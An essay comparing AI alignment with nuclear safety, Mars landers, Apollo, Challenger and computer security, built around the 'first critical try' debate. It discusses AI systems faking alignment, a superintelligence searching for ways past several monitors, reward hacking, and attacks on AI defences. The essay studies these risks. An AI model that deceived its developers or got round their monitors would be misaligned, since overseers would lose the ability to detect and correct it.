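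They write that engineers can calculate "roughly how powerful a nuclear weapon will be", but the yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo test exceeded the prediction by a factor of two and a half. If anything, this strengthens their argument, since AI developers understand their systems much less well than the Bravo designers understood theirs. The differences in how people behave are real, but governments and voters could change them, so they are reasons to think the problem is harder at present. LeCun and Pinker would reject most of the list's assumptions about the machine itself.

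The two lists also use different standards of comparison. A weapon designer wants an explosion, while a reactor designer has to keep a useful but dangerous process within limits, which is much closer to alignment. Compared with a reactor, AI still has most of the disadvantages on the list. A reactor can surprise its operators, as Chernobyl's did, but it can't work out what they are checking for. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people elsewhere can learn from a reactor explosion and do better, but do not expect this to be possible after a failure on the first critical try with AI.

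### Nuclear safety as a model for AI

Other people worried about AI think the nuclear industry has habits worth copying. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and arguing that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He wants layers of backup and slow, careful planning. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* adds that he also cited aviation as a model and considers occasional human error inevitable. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

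Nuclear engineers themselves learned largely by trial and error. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) describes the safety of today's reactors as the product of decades of work, including "extensive trial and error" across the industry. This doesn't defeat Robinson's argument, because a newcomer can copy a practice without repeating the accidents behind it. Backup systems, incident reports and operator training probably carry over well to AI, but knowledge of which faults to guard against does not. Reactor engineers learned much of that from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

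A different lesson is to rely less on added safeguards. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue that early reactors had inherent weaknesses which engineers controlled with safety devices, until Chernobyl showed that the devices could fail. They see the same pattern in language models, which acquire most of their abilities first and their values afterwards. They propose rewriting the training text so that a model learns values from the start, for instance by presenting facts as the experiences of a single narrator with a kind teacher.

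The diagnosis is plausible, but the paper offers its proposal as an idea to consider, without experiments. When a nuclear engineer calls a reactor safe by design, the claim rests on a specific physical property, such as a reaction that weakens when the water boils. Nobody has identified the corresponding property of a language model. Even in reactors, the property protects against only some accidents. The Fukushima reactors had it, and they shut down correctly when the earthquake struck. Their cores melted because the fuel kept giving off heat after the chain reaction stopped, and the tsunami had disabled the cooling.

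Governments could also require developers to prove safety in advance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds those on domestic safety rules "quite optimistic". Several call for an independent regulator with technical expertise, and some recommend "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to show that certain risks are below a fixed threshold before going ahead. Others look at nuclear liability law, which typically makes a plant's operator responsible for damage and requires insurance. But a threshold is useful only if the risk can be calculated reliably, and the dispute over Rasmussen's estimate shows how hard that can be even for a machine that engineers understand.

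Many of the works are warier about international control. Inspectors can count uranium more easily than they can monitor software, private companies lead AI development, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even where the two cases differ, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative. One of her examples is Ord's finding that Soviet spies got key ideas out of the wartime bomb project despite its extreme secrecy. He concludes that a leading AI developer can't count on a big enough lead over its rivals to leave safety research until the end.

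Companies might also police one another. In October 2026, Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* described the largest AI firms as hostages of one another, since one reckless company can push the rest to follow and damage them all. He thinks the nuclear industry, which managed to regulate itself, offers a blueprint. Joseph Rees used the same image in the title of his 1994 book on American nuclear safety, *Hostages of Each Other*.

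Rees was writing about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after Three Mile Island. The kind of valve that stuck open in that accident had also stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the warning had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. INPO began inspecting and grading every plant, and showed the utilities' chief executives one another's grades. In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Government regulators also became stricter over those years, so the improvement wasn't all due to INPO.

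The utilities had good reason to fear one another's mistakes. Three Mile Island killed nobody, as far as anyone can tell, but it hurt the whole industry. According to an essay quoted in Gruber (2026), the reactor pioneer Alvin Weinberg admitted in 1976 that public acceptance was the question "we missed rather badly". The essay links Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to the cancellation of more than a hundred planned American reactors, although rising costs and slower growth in demand had already doomed many of them.

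Most of those utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so a company lost little by telling the others what had gone wrong. AI companies, however, compete for the same customers and investors. New nuclear companies are in a similar position, and they have been less eager to let their peers inspect them. Futurism, citing E&E News, reports that several nuclear startups are avoiding requests to join INPO.

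## Spacecraft: systems that must work the first time

Engineers can shut down a reactor to replace a bad valve, but nobody can reach a spacecraft on its way to Mars. Before launch, its builders can only simulate the conditions it will meet. Some spacecraft have still worked on the first attempt. Pessimists think aligning a superintelligence will be similar, except that its builders would not survive a failure and so could not try again.

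### The first critical try

The pessimists' central argument appears in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and again in chapter 10 of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has four premises:

1. Developers can safely test their methods only on AI systems too weak to do irreparable harm.
2. The methods must later work on a system strong enough to do it.
3. The two systems differ in ways that affect whether the methods work.
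4. If the methods fail on the strong system, nobody gets to correct them.

If all four are true, people can no longer rely on trial and error when they need it most. The first critical try is the first time an AI system is powerful enough that people could not undo a failure of alignment. Developers may have aligned hundreds of weaker models by then, so it is "first" only in the sense that people could have recovered from any earlier failure. Steven Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the book's summary: "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap."

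The argument does not assume that alignment must be perfect. *A Cursed Problem*, the book's online supplement to the chapter, defines the task as reliably getting useful work from a superintelligence without a catastrophe. *AGI Ruin* sets an even lower standard, and would count a powerful AI as a success if it had a less than even chance of killing a billion people. Yudkowsky also thinks that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but that they will have to do it without one.

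Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Every new bridge has to carry traffic it has never carried before, and a car maker crashes a few cars and sells a million others. Few people worry about this, because the cars sold are nearly identical to the ones tested. So a pessimist has to explain what will change between the weak AI and the strong one, and why it matters. The usual answer is that the strong system could succeed in taking control, and would know it. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares testing weak systems to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, even though a thief who can think ahead will return the ten dollars.

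### When trial and error stops working

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the researcher John Wentworth argues more broadly that engineers may be unable to learn by trial and error even without a sudden jump in AI ability or a deceptive AI, most simply because nobody sees the problem.

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers write software that fails without a message. Customers have as much trouble as before, and the executive can no longer find out why. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same flaw, since it rewards a model for whatever looks good to the person rating it. Training removes some faults and makes others harder to notice. This could happen even with a weak model that isn't trying to deceive anyone.

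People may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The design works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether the generator would be easy to turn into a bomb. An AI could warn of this unprompted, but its user might not be able to tell a true warning from a false one.

His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did its damage over decades, so no short laboratory test would have revealed the scale of the harm. A longer test would have helped, but so would heeding the doctors who warned of slow, widespread poisoning at a government conference in 1925. The United States did not ban leaded petrol in road vehicles until 1996.

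Wentworth reasons that if trial and error works for alignment, people will probably survive anyway, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. That is sensible advice about where to put effort, but it isn't evidence of how likely those cases are.

### Producing the dangerous failures early

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts the pessimists' claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can build small models that show the failures they fear, including deception, and test remedies on them. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as they gradually become more intelligent, so no method would have to keep working through one enormous jump in intelligence.

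Yudkowsky does expect an enormous leap, but he replies that he never denied the value of experiments. *AGI Ruin* says that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. He doubts that they will learn enough, partly because of the order in which problems appear. If AI systems began pretending to be aligned after about half of the problems a superintelligence would pose had appeared, the other half would appear only once systems were already hiding things and tests had become less informative.

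Christiano answers that this adds less danger than it seems to, because researchers can study the pretence in advance. If they fail to solve that problem, the later ones hardly matter, because the first is fatal. If they solve it, they can trust their tests again and work through the remaining problems. This is a good reply if researchers can tell whether they have solved it, but a model that had only become better at pretending would give similar test results.

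Yudkowsky illustrates his doubts with invented numbers. In his example, 24 things change between the last harmless system and the first lethal one. Developers notice 12 of them in weaker models and deliberately produce another 6 in the laboratory, which leaves 6 that nobody foresaw. He concludes that if a third of the developers' methods fail under those 6 changes, everyone dies.

That conclusion depends on how the methods fit together. Take three safeguards, each with a two-thirds chance of surviving the unforeseen changes, and assume that they fail independently. The chance of success is

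(2/3)³ ≈ 30% if all three have to work, and

1 − (1/3)³ ≈ 96% if any one is enough.

Developers should prefer the second arrangement, for example several monitors, any of which can halt the system. But it is a strong assumption that the safeguards would fail independently. One wave disabled several safeguards at Fukushima, and a superintelligence that had found a way past one monitor would presumably look for a way past the others. Adler also notes that a scheme to catch a misaligned system and switch it off has to work the first time it matters. He is torn about this, since it seems that some such scheme ought to add safety.

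Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why there should be a clean break between AI systems weak enough to study and the first one past the point of no return. Without one, developers could use each generation to help make the next one safe. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) explores a version of this approach, in which developers start with a fairly capable AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and extend that willingness step by step. The essay still describes attempts to build a superintelligence this way as reckless and likely to fail.

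Yudkowsky answers the point about gradual change with the example of the fall of France. The French built the Maginot Line along their border with Germany after studying the First World War, and expected any attack through the Ardennes forest to be slow enough for them to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes one battalion after another, but still too quickly for the French to respond. Gradual progress in AI helps only if developers can find and fix faults faster than new ones arrive.

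A weakness of this example is that Germany also had only one try at that invasion, and succeeded. Having a single try makes a mistake more serious, but how likely a mistake is depends on the task. Spacecraft give some idea of how much that likelihood varies.

### Lost and landed on Mars

Countries have launched about fifty missions to Mars since 1960, and roughly half have failed. Landing is the hardest part. The table leaves out landers that never got away from Earth and two small probes that NASA lost along with a larger lander.

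| Built by | Landers sent | Landers that worked on the surface |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 9 |
| Soviet Union | 4 | 0 |
| Europe | 2 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 1 |

One Soviet lander reached the Martian surface intact in 1971 but stopped transmitting within two minutes. NASA's first two attempts, Viking 1 and Viking 2, both worked in 1976, and so did China's only attempt, in 2021. The Viking engineers knew from earlier probes how thin the Martian air is. In 1972 they used balloons and rockets to test the parachute high above New Mexico, where Earth's air is about as thin. This let them rehearse the riskiest parts of the landing under nearly the right conditions, though they could not rehearse the whole landing.

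*Irretrievability* dwells on how controllers lost contact with Viking 1. In November 1982 they sent the lander new software to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the data that kept its antenna pointed at Earth, so the lander could not receive a correction. Yudkowsky concludes that a probe with a repair system still can't be repaired if the fault is in that system. This is a fair warning to anyone who plans to fix a superintelligence after switching it on. But Viking 1 had been on Mars for more than six years when contact was lost, and its mission had been planned for 90 days.

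Mars Observer is a better example for pessimists. According to Nautilus' *This Mars Probe Went Missing* (2025), the spacecraft fell silent on 21 August 1993, a few days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators thought that propellant had probably leaked past valves during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes, and reacted when the spacecraft pressurised its tanks. They could not be certain, because controllers had switched off the transmitter to protect it during that step. Yudkowsky points out that no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leaking in weightlessness. The investigators also criticised NASA for relying too much on designs from satellites in Earth orbit. The hardware had a good record on those satellites, but they usually pressurise their tanks soon after launch, so the valves had never had to hold for so long.

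NASA lost two more missions in 1999, from more ordinary causes. Lockheed Martin built one of them, the Mars Climate Orbiter, and supplied software that reported the impulse from the spacecraft's small thrusters in pound-force seconds. The navigators read the figures as newton-seconds, so they underestimated each firing by a factor of about 4.45. The error added up over nine months. The spacecraft should have passed about 226 kilometres above Mars, but it came within about 57, too low to survive the atmosphere. The navigators had noticed that their figures didn't agree and had raised the discrepancy informally, but nobody resolved it before arrival.

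Ten weeks later the Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent. Its software had probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres up. Engineers had tested the legs, but the sensors were miswired, so the false signal did not appear. They fixed the wiring but did not repeat the test. To save money, the mission's planners had chosen not to have the lander send data during its descent, so the cause is only probable. A review panel concluded that the two missions were underfunded by at least 30%.

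All six landers NASA has sent since have worked. One of them, Curiosity, came down on cables from a hovering rocket platform in 2012, a method nobody could test as a whole on Earth. Its engineers tested the parts and used well-understood physics to simulate how they would behave together.

The failures of 1999 offer optimists some reassurance, because neither came from misunderstood physics. A more careful, better-funded team would probably have caught both errors. But ordinary carelessness can still lose a mission that nobody can repair, and AI developers have no equivalent of the physics that let Curiosity's team trust a simulation.

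### Webb and Hubble

The James Webb Space Telescope had far more ways to fail than a Mars lander. It was too large to fit in any rocket unfolded, so NASA launched it folded up on 25 December 2021. Over the next two weeks, it had to unfold a mirror 6.5 metres wide and a sunshield the size of a tennis court. It was headed 1.5 million kilometres away, too far for any repair crew to reach. Reviewers had counted 344 single points of failure, which are items with no backup that could each ruin the mission.

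If every one of those items had worked 999 times in 1,000, independently of the others, the chance that all of them worked would have been only

0.999³⁴⁴ ≈ 71%.

For a 95% chance of success, each item could fail no more than about once in 6,700 attempts. The engineers could not run thousands of trials of each item, so they relied on analysis, safety margins and long testing of the real hardware. They kept the Webb telescope and its instruments in a vacuum chamber in Houston for about 100 days, at the temperatures of deep space. The sunshield tore when they unfolded it on the ground. In 2018, after a test that imitated the noise of a launch, technicians found that screws and washers had come off the sunshield's cover. Webb worked on its first and only try, but any of these faults might have ended the mission if it had first appeared in space.

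The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion. Early plans had put the price at around $1 billion and the launch in 2007, so the project was one of the worst overruns in the history of science. NASA could accept the delay because no competitor was about to launch a worse telescope in its place.

Webb's engineers had also learned from Hubble, which NASA launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror. The makers had ground it precisely to the wrong curve because one lens in their main testing instrument was 1.3 millimetres out of position. Two simpler instruments had shown an error, but the makers trusted the more sophisticated one. Astronauts were able to fit corrective optics in 1993 only because Hubble was in a low orbit. The Webb team checked its mirror in more than one way and put small motors behind the segments to adjust them in space.

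Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get such systems right the first time, when they have strong theories and reliable tools. Webb was such a case. Reviewers could count its single points of failure because the engineers knew what every part was for, but nobody could list them for a language model.

### Apollo

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites the Moon landing as a case of people getting something complex right on the first try. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), he explains that people usually manage this by practising where the stakes are lower, in conditions similar enough to the real ones. He adds that pessimists fear developers can't practise this way with AI.

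NASA had a great deal of practice before it landed people on the Moon. Its first six Ranger probes all failed, including four that were meant to photograph the Moon or land instruments on it. Later robotic landers showed that the lunar surface would hold a spacecraft. On the second test flight of the Saturn V rocket, in April 1968, two engines shut down early, and engineers corrected the causes before the third flight, which carried a crew. Apollo 8 orbited the Moon that December, Apollo 9 tested the lunar lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 took it to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. For Apollo 11, which landed in July 1969, only the last 15 kilometres of the descent and the takeoff from the Moon were new.

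The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, and NASA accounted for more than 4% of US government spending in 1966. On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire in their capsule during a launch-pad rehearsal. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. But the cabin was full of pure oxygen at high pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the crew could not open the hatch, which swung inwards. Engineers redesigned the capsule, and a crew flew in it 21 months after the fire.

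In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13. During launch preparations, the tank's heater switches had welded shut because they could not handle the launch pad's voltage, and the heat damaged the wiring inside. The crew survived by using the lunar lander as a lifeboat. Nobody had planned for that exact accident, but a second vehicle with its own oxygen and power could help in many kinds of accidents.

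Six of the seven crews that set out to land on the Moon did so, but none of these flights was a critical try in the pessimists' sense, because NASA could lose a crew and carry on. Apollo still shows that an enormous, well-funded effort can narrow the gap between the final test and the real attempt. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on whether there is an equivalent of Apollo 10, a test that closely resembles the real attempt without its dangers.

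### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

NASA's next crewed spacecraft, the space shuttle, had a long run of successful flights, which a critical try lacks. That record helped to mislead the people who ran the shuttle program.

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against the hot gas inside. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into one of the rings. The design did not allow for any such damage. They calculated how much of a ring could erode before it stopped sealing, and judged the risk acceptable. Damage appeared on several later flights, but each shuttle returned safely, and engineers came to expect the damage they had first treated as a warning.

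On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and cold makes the rubber seals in the booster joints slower to spring back and close gaps. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

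The night before the Challenger launch, people in the discussion compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no clear pattern, because they had left out the flights without damage. O-rings had been damaged on all four launches with joints colder than 18°C, but on only three of about twenty warmer ones.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the launch decision for years and called what had happened the normalization of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, no disaster follows, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives. Vaughan found that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe.

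Their belief rested on 24 successful flights, which were weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle program eventually flew 135 missions and lost two vehicles, a rate of about 1 in 68. At that rate, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss is about 70%. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that NASA managers had put the risk at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100.

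Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are open to the same drift. They describe four causes. Commercial pressure shifts the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to stop a launch has to show it is dangerous. Past success reassures people. Divisions within an organisation keep warnings from those who could act on them. Outside overseers come to depend on the company they oversee. The first two causes were clearest at NASA, and the last was clearest in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies face all four at once. The companies compete to release models, treat each uneventful release as support for the next, and largely write and apply their own safety policies.

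They want each new generation of models to need its own evidence of safety, whatever happened with the last, and they want the people who can halt a release to be independent of those who want to ship it. These safeguards would matter even if Christiano is right that the scientific side of alignment may be manageable. He agrees with pessimists that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to stop and solve it. Challenger, similarly, was launched even though Thiokol's engineers had the relevant knowledge.

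The comparison is suggestive, but Barkett and colleagues concede that it proves little about AI companies. They chose three organisations because each had suffered a famous disaster, so these cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in every industry examined, including rail and healthcare. If drift is that common, most organisations that drift never have a disaster like Challenger. A company that loosens its safety policy may also have learned that the old one was needlessly strict. To distinguish this from drift, Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether companies revise their policies after new safety findings or after a competitor's release. They have not yet carried out that study.

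They also grant that AI companies discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA did before 1986. Openness may help, but NASA's later history is discouraging. After Vaughan published her account of Challenger in 1996, foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and striking the vehicle, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for satellite pictures, but managers turned them down. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing another seven astronauts.

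## Computer security: defence against attackers who adapt

The foam that struck Columbia's wing hit it by chance, but people who attack computer systems look for the weakest point and aim at it. Pessimists expect a misaligned superintelligence to look for weaknesses in human safeguards in the same way, so they consider computer security a better guide to alignment than aviation. The field's history supports their view that careful people overlook many flaws, but it gives much less support to their expectations about how much harm results.

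### Accidents and opponents

Suppose a program mishandles one input in a billion, and its users give it a thousand random inputs a day. It will fail about once in 2,700 years, so most engineers would call it reliable. But an attacker who finds a bad input can make it fail at will. Years of trouble-free use are good evidence that the program will keep working under the same kind of use, but only weak evidence that it will withstand an attacker who is looking for inputs it mishandles.

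Backups help less too, since a second lock doesn't stop a burglar who has copied the key if the same key opens both. Unlike hail, burglars also change their plans in response to defences. If a family fits a stronger front door, a burglar goes round to the kitchen window.

### Penetrate and patch

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Teams of testers tried to break into the available systems and nearly always succeeded. In a 1972 study for the Air Force, James Anderson concluded that nobody could make such systems secure by fixing flaws as they turned up. Two years later Paul Karger and Roger Schell reported ways to break into Multics, a system whose designers had paid unusual attention to security.

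A team that finds twenty security holes knows only that there were at least twenty. Because an attacker needs only one hole, the defender has to close them all, and any repair can open another. Schell and others wanted instead to put every decision about who may see what into one small program, called a security kernel, that people could check completely.

That took much longer than they hoped. In 2009 Australian researchers announced a computer-checked proof that a kernel called seL4 meets its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code, whereas a full operating system can have tens of millions. The proof also assumes that the processor behaves as documented. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of processor flaws that can leak a program's secrets even if the program contains no error.

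Cryptographers have misjudged attackers too. In 1977 Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, estimated that factoring a particular 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994 after about eight months of computing, largely because mathematicians had found better factoring methods.

Most of the software industry kept patching flaws. The managers of the CVE list, which gives each publicly known flaw a number, underestimated how many there would be. The list originally had room for fewer than 10,000 a year, and The Register (2013) reported that its managers needed more digits. In a message to them, the security researcher Eugene Spafford complained that the industry still worked on a "ship crap, fix it later" model (spaf, 2015). According to Cisco Talos, about 10,000 of the flaws recorded in 2025 belonged to three kinds that programmers had known about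 for decades.

### The security mindset

Security specialists think some people are much better than others at noticing how a system could go wrong. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier gives an example in *The Security Mindset* (Schneier on Security, 2008). He and a friend opened a toy ant farm and found a card to post to the company to get the ants. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post. Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

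Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks each one, for example by encrypting a password file in case a thief steals it. Someone with a security mindset has the computer store only scrambled versions of the passwords, which are enough to check a password but very hard to unscramble. This defence is better because it doesn't depend on keeping an encryption key secret. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, argues that such thinking matters most for a system so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices.

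Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would be such a system. If it wanted something its developers did not intend, and understood that their safeguards were blocking it, it would search for a case they had not considered. Developers would then need a sound reason to think each safeguard works, because their own failure to break it would be weak evidence. The argument's central assumption is that a misaligned AI would act like an opponent.

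A weaker version of the argument applies even without an attacker. Training is a search for whatever raises the score, so it can find a loophole in the scoring rule even though nothing in the process is trying to cheat, as in reward hacking.

### Whether an opponent need arise

Optimists object to the comparison with computer security because AI developers shape a model's goals, whereas a bank can't choose what burglars want. The mathematical rules that govern training don't change in response to being studied, so finding out which kinds of training produce honest models is ordinary science. Developers would face an opponent only if that work failed. On this view, their main job is to avoid creating an opponent, and anyone who assumes it already exists has skipped the question of whether training can prevent it.

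*I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* adds that machine learning tolerates changes unusually well. Developers can double a model's size or its training data, or replace one model with another, and the result usually still works. By contrast, doubling a rocket's fuel in flight would blow it up, and reordering the steps of a password check can ruin its security. The same discussion predicts that training will correct unwanted aims as they form.

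The reply works against anyone who cites computer security as evidence that a misaligned AI is likely. Security specialists know a lot about resisting attackers, but that knowledge is little help in predicting whether training will create one. The point that models are forgiving is weaker, because it concerns average performance. A model can improve on nearly every ordinary input and still fail badly on the few that an attacker would choose.

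Defenders can face an intruder even when no machine has hostile aims. According to LeCun, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing what people had asked. People also attack AI systems deliberately, whether or not the systems' own aims are good.

### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

In 2026 researchers learned how many flaws earlier reviewers had missed. The table shows how many flaws the CVE list recorded in selected years. The first two figures come from The Stack (2021) and the third from Cisco Talos. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the last figure, which was counted by the security company VulnCheck.

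| Year | Flaws recorded |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,579 |
| 2020 | 19,249 |
| 2025 | 48,196 |
| 2026, to 13 November | 100,222 |

Forecasts were too low again. At the end of September, Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported a projection of 96,000 recorded flaws for the whole year, and the count passed that with about seven weeks left. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, reports that VulnCheck thinks researchers found most of the year's flaws with the help of AI. Zero Day Clock points out that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so part of the growth only reflects a change in record-keeping.

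Many of the flaws were there before anyone recorded them, and recording a flaw is usually a step towards fixing it, so a higher count doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous in a year. In *Significant raise of reports*, a discussion among Linux users and developers, rgmoore (2026) shared another commenter's hope that people now report bugs faster than programmers write them, which would gradually clear the backlog. He added that this requires checking new code just as closely before anyone adopts it.

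### Why the internet still works

Attackers use very few of the flaws that are published. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) compared the number of flaws newly known to be in use by attackers with the number published in the same period. The ratio was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from 2.7% in late 2023. The share was similar for flaws found with AI, of which attackers had used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. Optimists can conclude that an attacker needs more than a flaw, and that a large increase in discoveries need not lead to many more break-ins.

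The ratio was still about 1.4% in mid-November, but the total was growing fast, so a steady share meant more attacks. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first six months, and Cornelißen puts VulnCheck's total at 1,363 by mid-November. If the two counts are comparable, the monthly number more than doubled, from about 80 to about 190. The median time from a flaw's publication to its known use also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. The ratio would fall if researchers filed more harmless bugs, so it is a poor measure of safety, and Zero Day Clock declines to calculate it.

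The better evidence for optimism is that billions of people bank and shop on software that its makers repair after release. Most attackers want money, so they have little reason to wreck the whole network, and most victims can recover. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread around the world and wiped computers at the shipping company Maersk. Maersk's staff rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. They were lucky, because the only surviving copy of some essential network data was in Ghana, on a machine that a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

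Defenders adapt too. In October 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, began taking reports of minor flaws in public so that more people could help fix them. Such successes get less attention than break-ins, and specialists build their reputations by finding flaws, so intuitions from computer security may be too pessimistic. But Maersk could recover because the attack left its staff and a copy of its data intact. Being able to patch flaws afterwards is much less reassuring when the first critical try has to succeed.

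### HAWK

Cryptographers try to find flaws in a design before anyone depends on it. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Digital signatures let people check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The American standards agency NIST invited experts to attack HAWK and its rivals. On 14 May, after 18 months of second-round evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the candidates that advanced.

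On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a much better attack. HAWK had by then been through two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography. For HAWK's smallest version, the work needed to recover a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, which is

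2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million times less.

Larger versions remained impractical to break, and doubling the key size would have restored their strength. But longer keys would have undermined HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026).

The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the attack applied known tools more thoroughly and used no fundamentally new mathematics. Two years of failed attacks by experts are therefore weaker evidence that a safeguard is secure than they might seem. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore 2026) is more optimistic, concluding that the evaluation worked as it should and that nobody had yet relied on HAWK. Both conclusions are right, but cryptographers leave years for public attack between proposing a design and using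 it, while AI companies often release a new model within months of the last.

Some designs do withstand attackers who adapt, and the AES cipher is a good precedent for optimists. Governments and companies have used it since 2001, and nobody has publicly found a practical attack on the full version. Anthropic's model sped up an attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling by a factor of at least 200, but that attack is still far from practical. Green explains that such ciphers are deliberately messy, whereas signature schemes need a tidy mathematical structure that attackers may be able to exploit. However, the designers of AES left a margin of extra rounds and could define exactly what counted as breaking the cipher, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a misaligned answer.

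### Adversarial examples

AI has had a security problem of its own since 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. In a well-known example from 2014, a classifier labelled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence, although people could not see the alteration. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

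A simplified case shows why an opponent's changes are so much more effective than random noise. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and that the weights are all the same size but some are positive and some negative. Random noise raises the total in some places and lowers it in others, so most of it cancels. Its typical effect grows with the square root of the count of numbers, which is about 388 here. An opponent who knows the weights can make every change push the total the same way, so the effect grows in proportion to the count. With changes no larger than the noise, the opponent has about 388 times the effect.

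Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, took part in four of the best-known efforts to test them, which all used attacks designed for each defence.

| Year | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 ways of detecting adversarial images | All 10 failed |
| 2018 | 9 defences accepted at one leading conference | 6 failed completely and 1 partly |
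| 2020 | 13 published defences | All 13 failed or were much weaker than reported |
| 2025 | 12 defences for language models | Attacks on most succeeded over 90% of the time |

The original papers on most of the defences in the 2025 study reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Those papers had usually tested the defences against fixed attacks rather than attacks adapted to each defence.

Researchers have made progress on narrower versions of the problem. In a standard test of one of the simplest versions, an attacker may change each colour value in a small picture by at most 8 steps out of 255. The best classifier labelled about 46% of the pictures correctly under attack in 2017 and about 74% in 2024, so the failure rate roughly halved in seven years. Without an attacker, good classifiers score around 99%.

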